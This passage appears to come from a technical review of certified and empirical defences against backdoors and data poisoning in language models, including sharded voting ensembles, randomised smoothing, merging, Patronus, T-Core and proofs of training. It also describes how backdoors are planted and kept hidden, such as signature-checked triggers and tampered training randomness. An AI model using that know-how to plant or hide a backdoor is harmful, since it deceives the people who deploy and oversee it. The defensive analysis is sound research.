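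Wicks, Ravisankar and colleagues (2025), in *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies*, get round this by choosing tokens whose text agrees. If one model's token is longer, that model pauses until the others have produced the same text. This improved machine translation in many of their tests, but it doesn't preserve the certificate, because the method adds up the models' log probabilities, which have no lower limit. One compromised model could block any continuation by giving it a probability close to zero, whereas under voting it would control only its own vote.

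Voting on bytes, the small units in which computers store text, would keep the certificate. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that models with different tokenizers can be compared using byte strings. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate a model's probabilities for the next byte. The method lists the valid token sequences that could cover the text so far, groups them by the byte that comes next, and adds up the probabilities in each group. Each voter could then vote for its most probable byte.

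Voting on bytes is slower than voting on tokens because a token often contains several bytes, so the ensemble has to vote several times as often, and every voter does a little extra calculation at each vote. The certified radius for a complete reply is the smallest radius at any step, because the reply stays the same only if every byte does. The voters should agree easily on most bytes in the middle of a word, but a close vote at the start of a single word could leave the whole reply with no certificate.

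Differences in phrasing are harder to fix. Voters from one base often agree because they share stock phrases, but voters from five bases may phrase the same advice in five ways. Suppose the voters from four sound bases begin their advice on cleaning a kitchen surface with "You should", "To sanitize", "First" and "Start by", with 12 votes for each. If the fifth base is bad, its 12 votes for the opening of a harmful reply are enough for a tie, even though 48 of the 60 voters were about to give safe advice. The builder could reduce such splits by fine-tuning all the voters on answers in one strict format.

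Another option is to let every voter write a complete reply and then choose among the replies. Wicks and colleagues mention LLM-Blender, which does this with a trained ranking model. This avoids the tokenizer problem, but one shared ranking model then selects every answer, and the vote certificate doesn't cover that model.

Adding bases may also mean accepting weaker ones. Suppose three of the five groups vote 11 to 1 on the clean review but the other two vote only 8 to 4, for a total of 49 to 11. One bad base then leaves a radius of 7, compared with 13 if all five groups had voted 11 to 1, and two bad bases leave no guarantee. The extra bases may not improve accuracy enough to make up for this, since models from different developers make many of the same mistakes.

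### Pretraining on separate parts of a corpus

The most thorough way to remove the shared model is to divide the pretraining corpus as well and pretrain each voter on its own part. A changed pretraining document then affects only one voter, just as a changed fine-tuning example does. On the clean review, the usual radius of 24 would cover any combination of 24 inserted or deleted pretraining documents and fine-tuning examples.

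The closest large-scale evidence comes from image classification. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, split 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, into up to 16 parts. They trained a separate classifier on each part, with no shared pretrained model. They also made the networks narrower as the number of parts grew, to keep total computation roughly constant.

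| Number of models | Right on the first guess | Right within 100 guesses | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 35.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours | 27 seconds |
| 7 | 26.0% | 88.7% | 3.0 hours | 45 seconds |
| 16 | 18.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours | 78 seconds |

The main drawback was lower accuracy, not longer training. With 1,000 possible classes, splitting the data into just three parts gave almost a third fewer correct first guesses than a single model trained on all of it. Voting recovered only some of the loss. A single model trained on a sixteenth of the data was right 10.9% of the time, and the ensemble of 16 was right 18.3% of the time. Wang and Feizi conclude that each member has to be reasonably accurate, and that a builder can estimate how many parts a task allows by training one model on a small fraction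 of the data. The loss was much smaller when they counted an answer as right if it was among 100 guesses, which suggests that partitioning suits easier tasks.

Partitioning also gave some protection beyond the certificate, depending on the trigger. When Wang and Feizi poisoned 1,281 photographs with a single black pixel, the attack success rate fell from 67% for one model to 0.35% for an ensemble of 16. With a black square of 16 by 16 pixels, it fell only from 99.5% to 99.0%. Each member had about 80 poisoned photographs, which was plenty to learn the square but too few to learn the single pixel reliably.

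Language models would face a similar loss of accuracy. Dividing 15 trillion tokens among 60 voters gives each 250 billion, enough for a model of 12.5 billion parameters at the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used. Such a model could be useful but would be far weaker than one trained on the whole corpus. Training all 60 would take about a sixtieth of the computation needed to train a single model on the whole corpus at the same ratio, because each voter would have a sixtieth of the data and a sixtieth of the parameters.

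Developers have also trained separate expert language models on different kinds of text, but these experts may still share one pretrained model. Branch-Train-Merge, a method from 2022, starts its experts from a seed model already trained on a mixture of text. A backdoor in the seed model could reach every expert, however carefully the developer separates the later data.

As a compromise, the developer could divide the corpus into five parts, pretrain one base on each and fine-tune 12 voters from each base. Each base would get 3 trillion tokens, and the certificate for five bases would apply. If the developer assigned documents to parts at random, an attacker who planted 1,250 documents would have about 250 in each part, which might be enough to reach all five bases. Assigning whole websites instead would confine an attacker who controls one site to a single base, however many pages they add.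 But only one base would then learn from Wikipedia, and text that other sites copy from Wikipedia could still carry poison into the other parts.

The developer would also have to prevent the attacker from influencing the tokenizer. Developers normally build a tokenizer by counting how often sequences of characters occur in the training text. If all five bases used a tokenizer built from the whole corpus, a poisoned document could in principle alter it and, through it, every base. Building the shared tokenizer from separate, trusted text would avoid this and still let the voters vote token by token.

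## Certifying or cleaning the shared model

Using several base models limits how many votes one bad model can control. A builder who keeps a single base model needs evidence about that model instead. Some remedies provide a proof, others a measured drop in attack success, and others only a record of where the model or its data came from. Only a proof can extend the vote certificate, and the extended certificate then also depends on the proof's premises.

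### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one whose answer cannot change much when its input changes slightly. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

For text, the noise can consist of deleting words at random. Suppose the system deletes each word with probability $\omega$, and an attacker inserts $n$ words into a review. With probability $\omega^n$ the system deletes all $n$ of them, which leaves a random excerpt of the clean review. The attacker can affect only the remaining copies. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies of the clean review get a certain answer, that answer still wins on the altered review whenever

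$$p-(1-\omega^n)>\tfrac12.$$

This argument assumes nothing about the classifier, so it works even if the base model has a backdoor, but only for triggers up to a certain length.

In practice, the system has to estimate $p$ from a finite number of copies. If 20 copies all get the same answer, $p$ is at least 0.861 with 95% confidence. Deleting 90% of the words then certifies the answer against four inserted words, but leaves the classifier only a tenth of each review.

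### Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing

He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, adapted this idea to language models fine-tuned from a poisoned base model. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model on clean data. After each training step, cap the size of the weights and add Gaussian noise to the ten layers nearest the output.
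2. Make 20 copies of the finished model and add fresh noise to those layers in each copy.
3. When a text arrives, search it for suspect passages. The search edits one passage at a time and gives a high score to passages where an edit greatly changes the model's output probabilities.
4. Give each copy its own randomly edited version of the text. The edits insert, delete, replace or swap tokens, and are more frequent in the suspect passages.
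5. Return the answer that most copies choose.

In software testing, fuzzing means feeding a program altered inputs to expose its faults. Here the search lets the system scramble a likely trigger thoroughly while leaving most of the text readable.

The stated goal is for the tampered model to answer a text containing the trigger as a clean model would answer the same text without it. A vote certificate does not compare these two answers.

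The theorem gives a radius $R$, the fraction of a text's $L$ tokens that the attacker may change. Let $y^*$ be the clean model's answer to the clean text, and let $p$ be a lower bound, at confidence $1-\alpha$, on the share of noisy copies that choose $y^*$. The system returns $y^*$ on the triggered text, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, if

$$p-\beta\,(1-\omega^{RL})>\tfrac12.$$

Here $\omega$ is the probability of randomising each token of the trigger, and He and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 for a model trained to convergence. The result depends on these premises, some of them implicit:

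- On the clean text, the smoothed version of the tampered model already gives the same answer as a model fine-tuned from a clean base.
- The trigger has at most $RL$ tokens, and the search has included all of it in the suspect passages.
- Randomising every token of the trigger removes its effect.
- The fine-tuning data are clean.

### Does the proof cover any tampered base model?

The theorem has no term for how much the attacker changed the weights. Read literally, it covers any tampered base model, but only because its first premise assumes that the tampered and clean models agree on clean text. An attacker who wants to stay hidden will usually preserve that agreement, but the proof does not establish it. He et al. say the premise holds approximately if the learning rate is small enough. A small learning rate keeps the fine-tuned model close to the downloaded one, which helps only if the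 downloaded one was sound.

A smoothing proof for the weights themselves would cover only a very small change. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard theorem certifies changes with Euclidean norm up to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is a lower bound on the probability of the winning output and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With the paper's $\sigma=0.01$ and a unanimous vote of 20 copies, this limit is about 0.011. The ten noisy layers of BERT contain roughly 71 million weights. If an attacker spread the change evenly, each weight could move by about 0.0000013, a fifteenth of how far a single training step can move it at the paper's learning rate. The calculation also leaves out any growth in the difference during fine-tuning. BERT's embeddings and two lowest layers receive no noise, so the proof would not cover changes there.

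The targeted edits also complicate the proof. The usual proof works because the system applies the same noise rule to the clean and triggered texts, so the results match once the trigger is gone. Here a search determines where the noise goes, and it may select different passages in the two texts. In "This movie is great", it might select "great", but with "cf" in front it might select "cf". The two sets of noisy copies then differ even when the edits remove "cf" every time, and a rigorous proof would need to account for that difference.

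He and colleagues report an average radius of 35% of tokens on film reviews and a maximum of 49%. They appear to have measured these by altering test texts rather than calculating them from the theorem. In a 20-token review, 35% is seven tokens. Even if all 20 copies agreed, the theorem would cover a seven-token trigger only if the system randomised each of its tokens with a probability of about 94%.

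They also report that 78.9% of film reviews were classified correctly and certified against changes to 10% of their tokens. Accuracy under an attack of that size should never fall below the certified figure, yet one attack on BERT reduced accuracy to 73.3%. The two tests may have used different attacks or longer triggers, but a builder should not rely on the certified figure until somebody explains the gap.

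As a practical defence, the method did better than its competitors. Against three pretraining attacks on BERT, it held attack success to between 19% and 45% across three datasets, compared with 34% to 53% for TextGuard. The 45% overstates the harm, because the model also classified 73% of triggered reviews correctly in that test. With only two possible labels, some of the reviews counted as attack successes must have been ones for which the attacker's label was right. Attack success in the same test was 51% without the weight noise, so the noise, which is the part of the method aimed at the tampered weights, lowered it by only six points. In another test, Llama 3 8B wrote violent stories in response to 92% of triggered prompts without the defence and 28% with it.

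Large radii also cause errors when a small edit changes the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the trigger is the word "not", which turns "The movie is worth watching" into "The movie is not worth watching". The defended model classifies the altered sentence as positive, and He and colleagues count this as a success. Any classifier certified against one inserted word on both sentences must give them the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

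### Combining smoothing with the vote

Vote certificates and Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing cover almost opposite kinds of attacker. The table also includes Rose and Oprea's framework, which allows the attacker to change both the training data and the test input.

| | Vote certificate | Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing | Rose and Oprea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Up to $r$ insertions or deletions | Assumed clean | Up to a set number of altered examples |
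| Base model | The same on both sides, good or bad | Tampered on one side, clean on the other, with agreement on clean text assumed | Part of the fixed learning procedure |
| Test input | Unchanged | Up to $RL$ tokens changed | Moved by up to a set distance |
| Source of the votes | Models trained on separate shards | Noisy copies of one fine-tuned model | Models trained on random, noisy samples of the data |

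The 20 copies in Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing all come from one fine-tuned model, so a poisoned fine-tuning example can affect every copy. A builder could apply the whole method separately inside each voter of a sharded ensemble. The vote certificate would still hold if the builder fixed all the random choices, but agreement with a clean base model would still be an unproved assumption.

Rose and Oprea cover changes to both the training data and the test input in a single proof. They train on random samples of the data with added noise, and add noise to the test input. They then bound how much each permitted change can shift the resulting probabilities, and combine the bounds. The result is a region rather than a single radius. It gives, for example, how much the test input may change for each number of altered training examples.

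For text, a builder could combine ordinary word deletion with the vote by a simple count. Suppose $s$ of the $k$ voters choose the winning answer and each has a smoothing certificate against $e$ inserted words. In the worst case, all the other voters choose the same rival. The answer then survives $e$ inserted words and $r$ changes to the fine-tuning data together if

$$s-(k-s)\ge 2r+1.$$

This combination is a proposal derived from the two proofs, not a published method. If 50 of the 60 film-review voters have a certificate for "positive" against one inserted word, the gap is 40 and the radius is 19. The guarantee requires no assumption about the base model. If "cf" is in the review, the certificate guarantees that the ensemble would have given the same answer without it. A separate test on clean, labelled reviews can measure how often that answer is right.

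The difficulty is the amount of computation required. For 95% confidence in all 60 certificates together, each voter needs a stricter test. With 20 noisy copies per voter, each answer would take 1,200 model runs, and even unanimous agreement would be enough to certify a voter only if the system deleted about 80% of the words. With 1,000 copies per voter, deleting just over half the words could be enough, but each answer would take 60,000 runs. A five-word trigger such as "I watched this 3D movie" would require still more deletion. This certificate wouldn't cover a trigger based on sentence structure, which could change the whole text.

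### Cleaning the base model before splitting the data

An approach that needs less computation is to remove the backdoor from the base model once and then fine-tune every voter from the cleaned version. Regularised LoRA is instead meant to suppress the backdoor separately in each voter.

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tried averaging the weights of several models with the same architecture. They merged five BERT models, each with a different backdoor, and one clean model. On film reviews, average attack success fell from 95.0% to 23.1%, close to the 18.4% for a clean model, and accuracy on ordinary reviews didn't suffer. Merging dilutes whatever only one model has learned. Merging worked less well when the backdoored model had trained for longer. When a backdoored model trained for nine passes over the data was merged with a clean model trained for three, one attack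 still succeeded 67% of the time.

In those main experiments, attackers planted the backdoors during fine-tuning, so the models did not inherit a common one. Averaging the voters of an ensemble would not dilute a backdoor in their shared base model. If voter $i$ has weights $\theta+\Delta_i$, the average is

$$\theta+\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_i,$$

which still contains all of $\theta$. It also replaces the separate votes with a single model, so the vote certificate no longer applies.

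*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for the triggers and trains the model to ignore them. It targets backdoors designed to work on any later task, in which a trigger word makes the model represent almost any text by the same list of numbers. In one poisoned BERT model, the representations of different texts with the same trigger had a similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.65 in a clean model. After finding words that have this effect, Patronus trains the base model to represent a text with the trigger as it represents the text without it. It uses a frozen copy of the original model to keep the other representations from drifting.

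This procedure can run before the builder splits the fine-tuning data, and it needs only general text such as Wikipedia articles. The cleaned base model therefore meets the vote certificate's requirement that it not depend on the fine-tuning data.

*Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents T-Core, a method for image models that does use the fine-tuning data. T-Core selects a small set of examples that look trustworthy because they keep the same neighbours in successive layers of the network. It then deliberately damages the model's performance and learns which channels (groups of weights that detect particular features) contribute most to restoring it on the trusted examples. Finally, it resets the least useful tenth of the channels and retrains them.

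Running T-Core once on the full dataset would break the proof of the vote certificate, because a few poisoned examples could then influence the model that every voter shares. Running it on separate trusted data would avoid this. So would running it within each voter, on that voter's shard, but a shard of 100 examples may be too small.

The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning, with and without cleaning. The last column gives the rate for a clean model where the paper reports one.

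| Method and attack | Task | Without cleaning | With cleaning | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, average of five attacks | Film reviews | 95.0% | 23.1% | 18.4% |
| Merging, average of five attacks | Matching questions to answers | 98.9% | 26.5% | 15.4% |
| Patronus, POR-2 | Film reviews | 99.6% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Patronus, POR-2 | Offensive posts | 100% | 45.6% | 30.9% |
| Patronus, POR-2 | News topics | 91.4% | 3.5% | 5.6% |
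| T-Core, BadEncoder | Traffic signs | 99.6% | 0.4% | – |
| T-Core, DRUPE | House numbers | 96.3% | 4.0% | – |

Patronus brought attack success close to the clean rate on most tasks, but not on offensive posts. T-Core kept attack success below 4% in all 17 tests where the image model was poisoned but the later fine-tuning data was clean. T-Core sometimes reduced accuracy, in one case from 75% to 62%, but on traffic signs accuracy rose from 81% to 90%.

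Older methods did badly in the same settings. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean data, left the POR-2 attack working on 60% of film reviews. Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that removes channels with unusually large weights, on the theory that backdoors use them. In their fine-tuned image models, no configuration of this method gave both high accuracy and low attack success. Assumptions based on models trained from scratch may therefore fail for models fine-tuned from a poisoned base.

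Zhao and colleagues also tested Patronus against attackers who knew how its search worked. Two of their three modified attacks weakened the backdoor. The third made the effects of different triggers more alike, and its success rate on four tasks fell from between 62% and 100% before cleaning to below 8% afterward. This is good evidence that Patronus can resist that kind of evasion, but the attacker still used words as triggers and preset representations as targets. Most of the tests also used older models such as BERT, and the largest language model in the main extension had 1.3 billion parameters.

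A builder has to measure attack success after fine-tuning, not just after cleaning. Jin and colleagues found that cleaning reduced attack success to below 4% in image models, but that it rose by up to 47 points after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why the guarantee remains conditional

The vote certificate compares two ensembles built on the same base model. Cleaning replaces that model in both, so the guarantee is still conditional on the base model. Removing this condition would require a proof that cleaning makes any tampered model an attacker supplies behave correctly on triggered inputs.

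None of the cleaning experiments provides such a theorem. They show how well each method worked against particular attacks, and a future attacker may use a different attack. A drop in attack success from 99.6% to 9.0% is a good reason to use the cleaned model, but it can't be converted into a larger certified radius. The 9.0% was also measured on single models, so it doesn't show how often the attacker would win an ensemble's vote.

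### Detection and its limits

If a reliable test could show that a base model had no backdoor, cleaning would be unnecessary. Patronus found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 15 clean ones. With only 15 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. Finding every trigger was harder. After five rounds of searching, Patronus had found 99% to 100% of single-token triggers but only 77% to 86% of whole-word triggers. Across both kinds, about half of the words it flagged were not ones the attackers had planted.

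If Patronus finds a suspected trigger, the builder can test it on the model. A negative result is much harder to interpret, because Patronus searches for words that make representations cluster together and could miss a backdoor that works in some other way.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no efficient test can find every backdoor, assuming standard cryptography is secure. One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker modifies the classifier to check whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose.

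An attacker who has the key can activate the backdoor by making small changes to an input. No practical amount of testing without the key will find an input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. The signature that activates the backdoor depends on the rest of the input, so there is no fixed trigger word to search for.

Someone who can read the weights might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues designed another backdoor that stays hidden even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and detecting the tampering would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. This result covers certain simple models built from random features, and it doesn't show that an attacker can hide a backdoor equally well in a large language model. It does rule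 out a general guarantee that inspecting the weights will always reveal a backdoor.

Later work showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues did this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) by using known structure in the task. For example, suppose the right answers are a linear function $f$ of the input. Then for any $r$,

$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r).$$

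The defender can run the suspect model on $x+r$ and $r$ for many random values of $r$, without running it on $x$ itself, and subtract the second output from the first each time. If the model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, most of these differences will be close to the correct output for $x$, and a robust average will recover it. A trigger in $x$ has no effect because the random shift hides it.

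This gives a proof for every tampered model that is accurate enough on ordinary inputs, which the defender can measure. The proof extends to tasks whose answers are close to a polynomial or to a function made up mostly of a few simple periodic patterns. Nobody knows of comparable structure in film reviews or tool requests, so a builder can't work out whether a review is positive by adding random text to it and subtracting the answers.

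### Signed weights, open data and proofs of training

Records of a model's origin can rule out some attacks without any search for triggers. If a publisher signs the hash of a weight file, anyone who downloads the file can detect tampering in transit, but the signature does not protect against a dishonest publisher or poisoned training data. Cleaning changes the hash, so the publisher's signature no longer covers the model the builder uses. The builder would have to keep the signed original and a reproducible record of the cleaning.

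Outsiders can look for the poison when the training data are public. The Allen Institute for AI published the training data for OLMo 2, the model family in Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling experiment. If an operator noticed that the model called the wrong tool when requests contained a strange phrase, investigators could search the data for that phrase. Without such a clue, the search is much harder. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents would make up one in every 36 million tokens of a corpus the size of Llama 3's, and they might look like ordinary web pages.

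Publishing a dataset doesn't prove that the developer trained on it, or on nothing else. A proof of training is meant to show both. In Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 proposal by Jia and colleagues, the developer saves the weights at intervals and records which data was used between saves. A verifier then repeats some of the training steps and checks that the results match the saved weights. Different hardware gives slightly different results, so the verifier has to allow a small margin, which an attacker might exploit. Cryptographic proofs can avoid both the margin and the need to reveal the data, but they require far more computation, and early demonstrations used much smaller networks than today's language models.

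Even a perfect proof of training would show only that a particular procedure turned particular data into particular weights. If the data contained 250 poisoned documents, the proof would be valid and the model could still have a backdoor.

These records are most useful for checking the premises of another proof. A builder who publishes the hash of the chosen base model before collecting any fine-tuning data can show that the choice didn't depend on those data. If a certificate requires several base models to be trained on separate parts of a corpus, proofs of training could show that each model used only its own part.
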